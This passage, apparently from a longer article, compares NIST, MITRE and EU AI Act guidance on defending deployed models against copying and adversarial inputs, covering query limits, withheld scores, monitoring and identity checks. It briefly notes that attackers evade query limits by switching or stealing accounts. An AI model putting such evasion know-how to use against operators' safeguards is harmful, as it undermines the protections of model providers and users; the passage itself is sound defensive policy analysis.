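NIST is cautious about these four measures. Its current taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues, March 2025) has had only small corrections listed since publication. NIST considers three defences resilient for classifiers, and none of them is among the four. It mentions limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones as ways to prevent model copying, but warns that well-resourced attackers can get around these measures and that they "should be used with caution".

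The taxonomy is more favourable to these measures for language models. It lists monitoring, bans and identity checks as possible defences, along with limits on queries and on access to log-probabilities and settings such as logit bias. The guidance is voluntary.

MITRE recommends all four measures in the July 2026 release of its catalogue. It advises organisations to limit the release of their production models and of similar ones. For classifiers and other predictive systems, it recommends returning only the information the application needs, which may mean withholding or rounding the scores. Its advice on query limits is more detailed than NIST's. It recommends that operators combine short-term limits with longer-term quotas, and watch for attackers who switch accounts or use stolen ones.

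MITRE also tells operators to verify users' identities before granting access to a production model. That would rule out public services without log-in, for which the OWASP AI Exchange makes an exception. MITRE's catalogue gives each measure's purpose but not the number of queries or flags to allow, so an operator still has to do calculations like those above.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures "to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including adversarial inputs. The article doesn't require secret parameters, hidden scores, rate limits or any other specific technique. Monitoring fits the duties to detect and respond, and Article 12 requires high-risk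 systems to be able to record events automatically. A provider that only slowed down an attacker's search for adversarial inputs would probably struggle to show that its system was resilient, because the model would still get those inputs wrong.

The marketplace's weapons filter isn't among the Act's listed high-risk uses, but a melanoma tool could be covered as a medical device. Its provider would also have to follow Article 13, which requires a system to be transparent enough for the people using it to interpret its output. Hiding the scores from doctors to satisfy Article 15 might therefore breach Article 13.

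The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for most of the listed uses and a year later for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.
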